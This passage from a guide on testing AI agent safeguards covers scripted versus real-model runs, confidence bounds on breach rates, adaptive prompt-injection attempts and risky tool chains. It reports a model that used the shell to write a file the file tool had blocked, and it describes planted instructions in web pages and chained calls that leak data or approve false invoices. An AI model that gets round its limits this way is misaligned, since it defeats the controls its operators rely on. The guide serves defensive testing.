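In a real-model run, the tester gives the agent an ordinary task in which the forbidden action would be useful. This shows whether the agent takes that action in practice. It can also reveal routes that the script's writer didn't think of. In tests by Li and colleagues, for example, the model used the shell to write a file that the file tool had blocked.

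If the script gets through but the real model never tries, as happened with Claude Code in the network test, only the model's behaviour prevents the harm. A new model or a planted instruction could change that behaviour at any time, so the company should count the limit as missing. If the harness blocks the script but the real model succeeds, the model has found another route, which the tester should add to the script.

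### How many runs are enough

A real model may act differently each time, so a handful of runs can mislead. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which underlying rates are consistent with a result. If something happens in all n of n runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is

n / (n + 3.84)

If a limit holds in all n runs, the highest breach rate consistent with the result is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). The number 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence.

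| Runs, all with the same result | The observed result happens at least | The opposite happens at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% |
| 20 | 84% | 16% |
| 50 | 93% | 7% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |
| 380 | 99% | 1% |

Many of the findings by Li and colleagues rest on seeing the same result in five runs out of five. That is plenty for a scripted call, but for a real model it supports only the claim that the result occurs at least 57% of the time. They describe their experiments as tests of "whether a boundary holds, not how often an attack succeeds", and five runs suit that purpose.

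A company needs about 380 runs without a breach to put the upper bound on the breach rate at 1%. One breach in those 380 runs would raise the bound to about 1.5%. Even 1% may be too high, because an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day could cause ten breaches daily at that rate. Where a breach could cause serious harm, adding a limit that a scripted run can verify takes less work than continuing to test the model.

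The interval accounts only for chance variation. It assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and 380 repeats of one prompt do not show how the model would respond to another. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, 24 leaks in 25 runs are consistent with a leak rate of 80–99%, but only for that prompt. Testing many different tasks is a better guide to real use than repeating one.

### When the attacker can try again

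An attacker who plants instructions in web pages or bug reports can try again after a failure. In Anthropic's Gray Swan figures for Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, the attack success rate rises from about 0.1% for a single attempt to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

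The measured figure is lower even though the attackers were learning as they went, but rounding could explain the whole gap. A true rate from 0.05% to 0.15% rounds to 0.1%, and independent attempts at those rates would give a figure between 5% and 14%.

The attempts also may not be independent, because some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of 50 and never in the rest. The average success rate for single attempts is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts per scenario would almost certainly break the weak one and none of the others, so about 2% of scenarios would be broken. Adaptation can raise that share, since an attacker who learns from failures may break a scenario that resisted the first attempt. The 5–6% could reflect both effects, so it isn't evidence that adapting helps an attacker little.

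A company that tested each of 380 scenarios once would probably miss this risk. If the true success rate were 0.1% per attempt, the company would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no successful attack. It could then report an upper bound of 1% for single attempts, while a persistent attacker might succeed several times as often. A better test gives the attacker a fixed number of attempts in each scenario and counts each scenario as one result. Testing 50 scenarios with 100 attempts each takes up to 5,000 attempts, and even if no attack succeeds, the upper bound per scenario is still 7%.

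### Tools in combination

Tests of single actions miss the harmful combinations that OpenAI warns about, so a company needs to test those too.

Ten tools can form 90 ordered pairs, and the number of possible chains grows quickly with length. A tester can reduce the number of pairs to test by sorting the tools by what they do. If four of the ten can read confidential data and three can send data out, 12 pairs could cause a leak. For each pair, a script uses the first tool to read a record containing a marker, then tries to send the marker to a server the company runs using the second.

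Other chains of calls give the agent a right nobody intended. Suppose the invoice agent may create purchase orders and pay any invoice that matches one. To test for this flaw, a script could create an order, match a false invoice to it and request payment in a test copy of the payment system. Each call is allowed on its own, so testing the calls separately would not reveal the flaw.

Some chains continue after the agent has finished. OpenAI recommends following the path to the affected system and confirming there that the limit works. For the parser bug, the script could add a test that looks for a dummy production secret, then open a draft pull request. The tester would check the pipeline's log to see whether the unreviewed test found the secret, because the agent's sandbox would show nothing wrong either way.

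### When to test again

OpenAI advises companies to record in the threat model which changes should trigger another review. The kind of change determines which tests to repeat.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the harness | It may read the same policy differently | Policy check and scripted runs |
| New model | It may try actions that the old model didn't | Real-model runs |
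| Edited policy or new policy source | A rule may disappear or lose priority | Policy check and scripted runs |
| New tool, or a new function in an old one | It may complete a harmful chain | Both kinds of run, with combinations |
| New approved domain or credential | The agent may gain more functions than it needs | Scripted network and credential tests |
| New client or operating system | Some controls may not apply there | The whole acceptance test |

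A new model makes earlier results from runs with the real model unreliable, however many runs they covered. Scripted runs don't need to be repeated, because they use a script in place of the model.

Some changes to an agent's limits are easy to miss because nobody edits the agent or its policy. For example, a company using Copilot can let its teams override certain settings. If an employee belongs to several teams, Copilot uses the least restrictive of the teams' values for each setting (GitHub, 2026). Adding someone to a second team can therefore loosen that person's limits, except for settings the company has locked.

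A company can pin a local tool to one version, but the operator of a remote MCP server can change it without notice at any time after approval. Anthropic recommends trying any remote tool from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first. That trial covers only the version running that day, so the company should also repeat the scripted tests of remote tools on a schedule.
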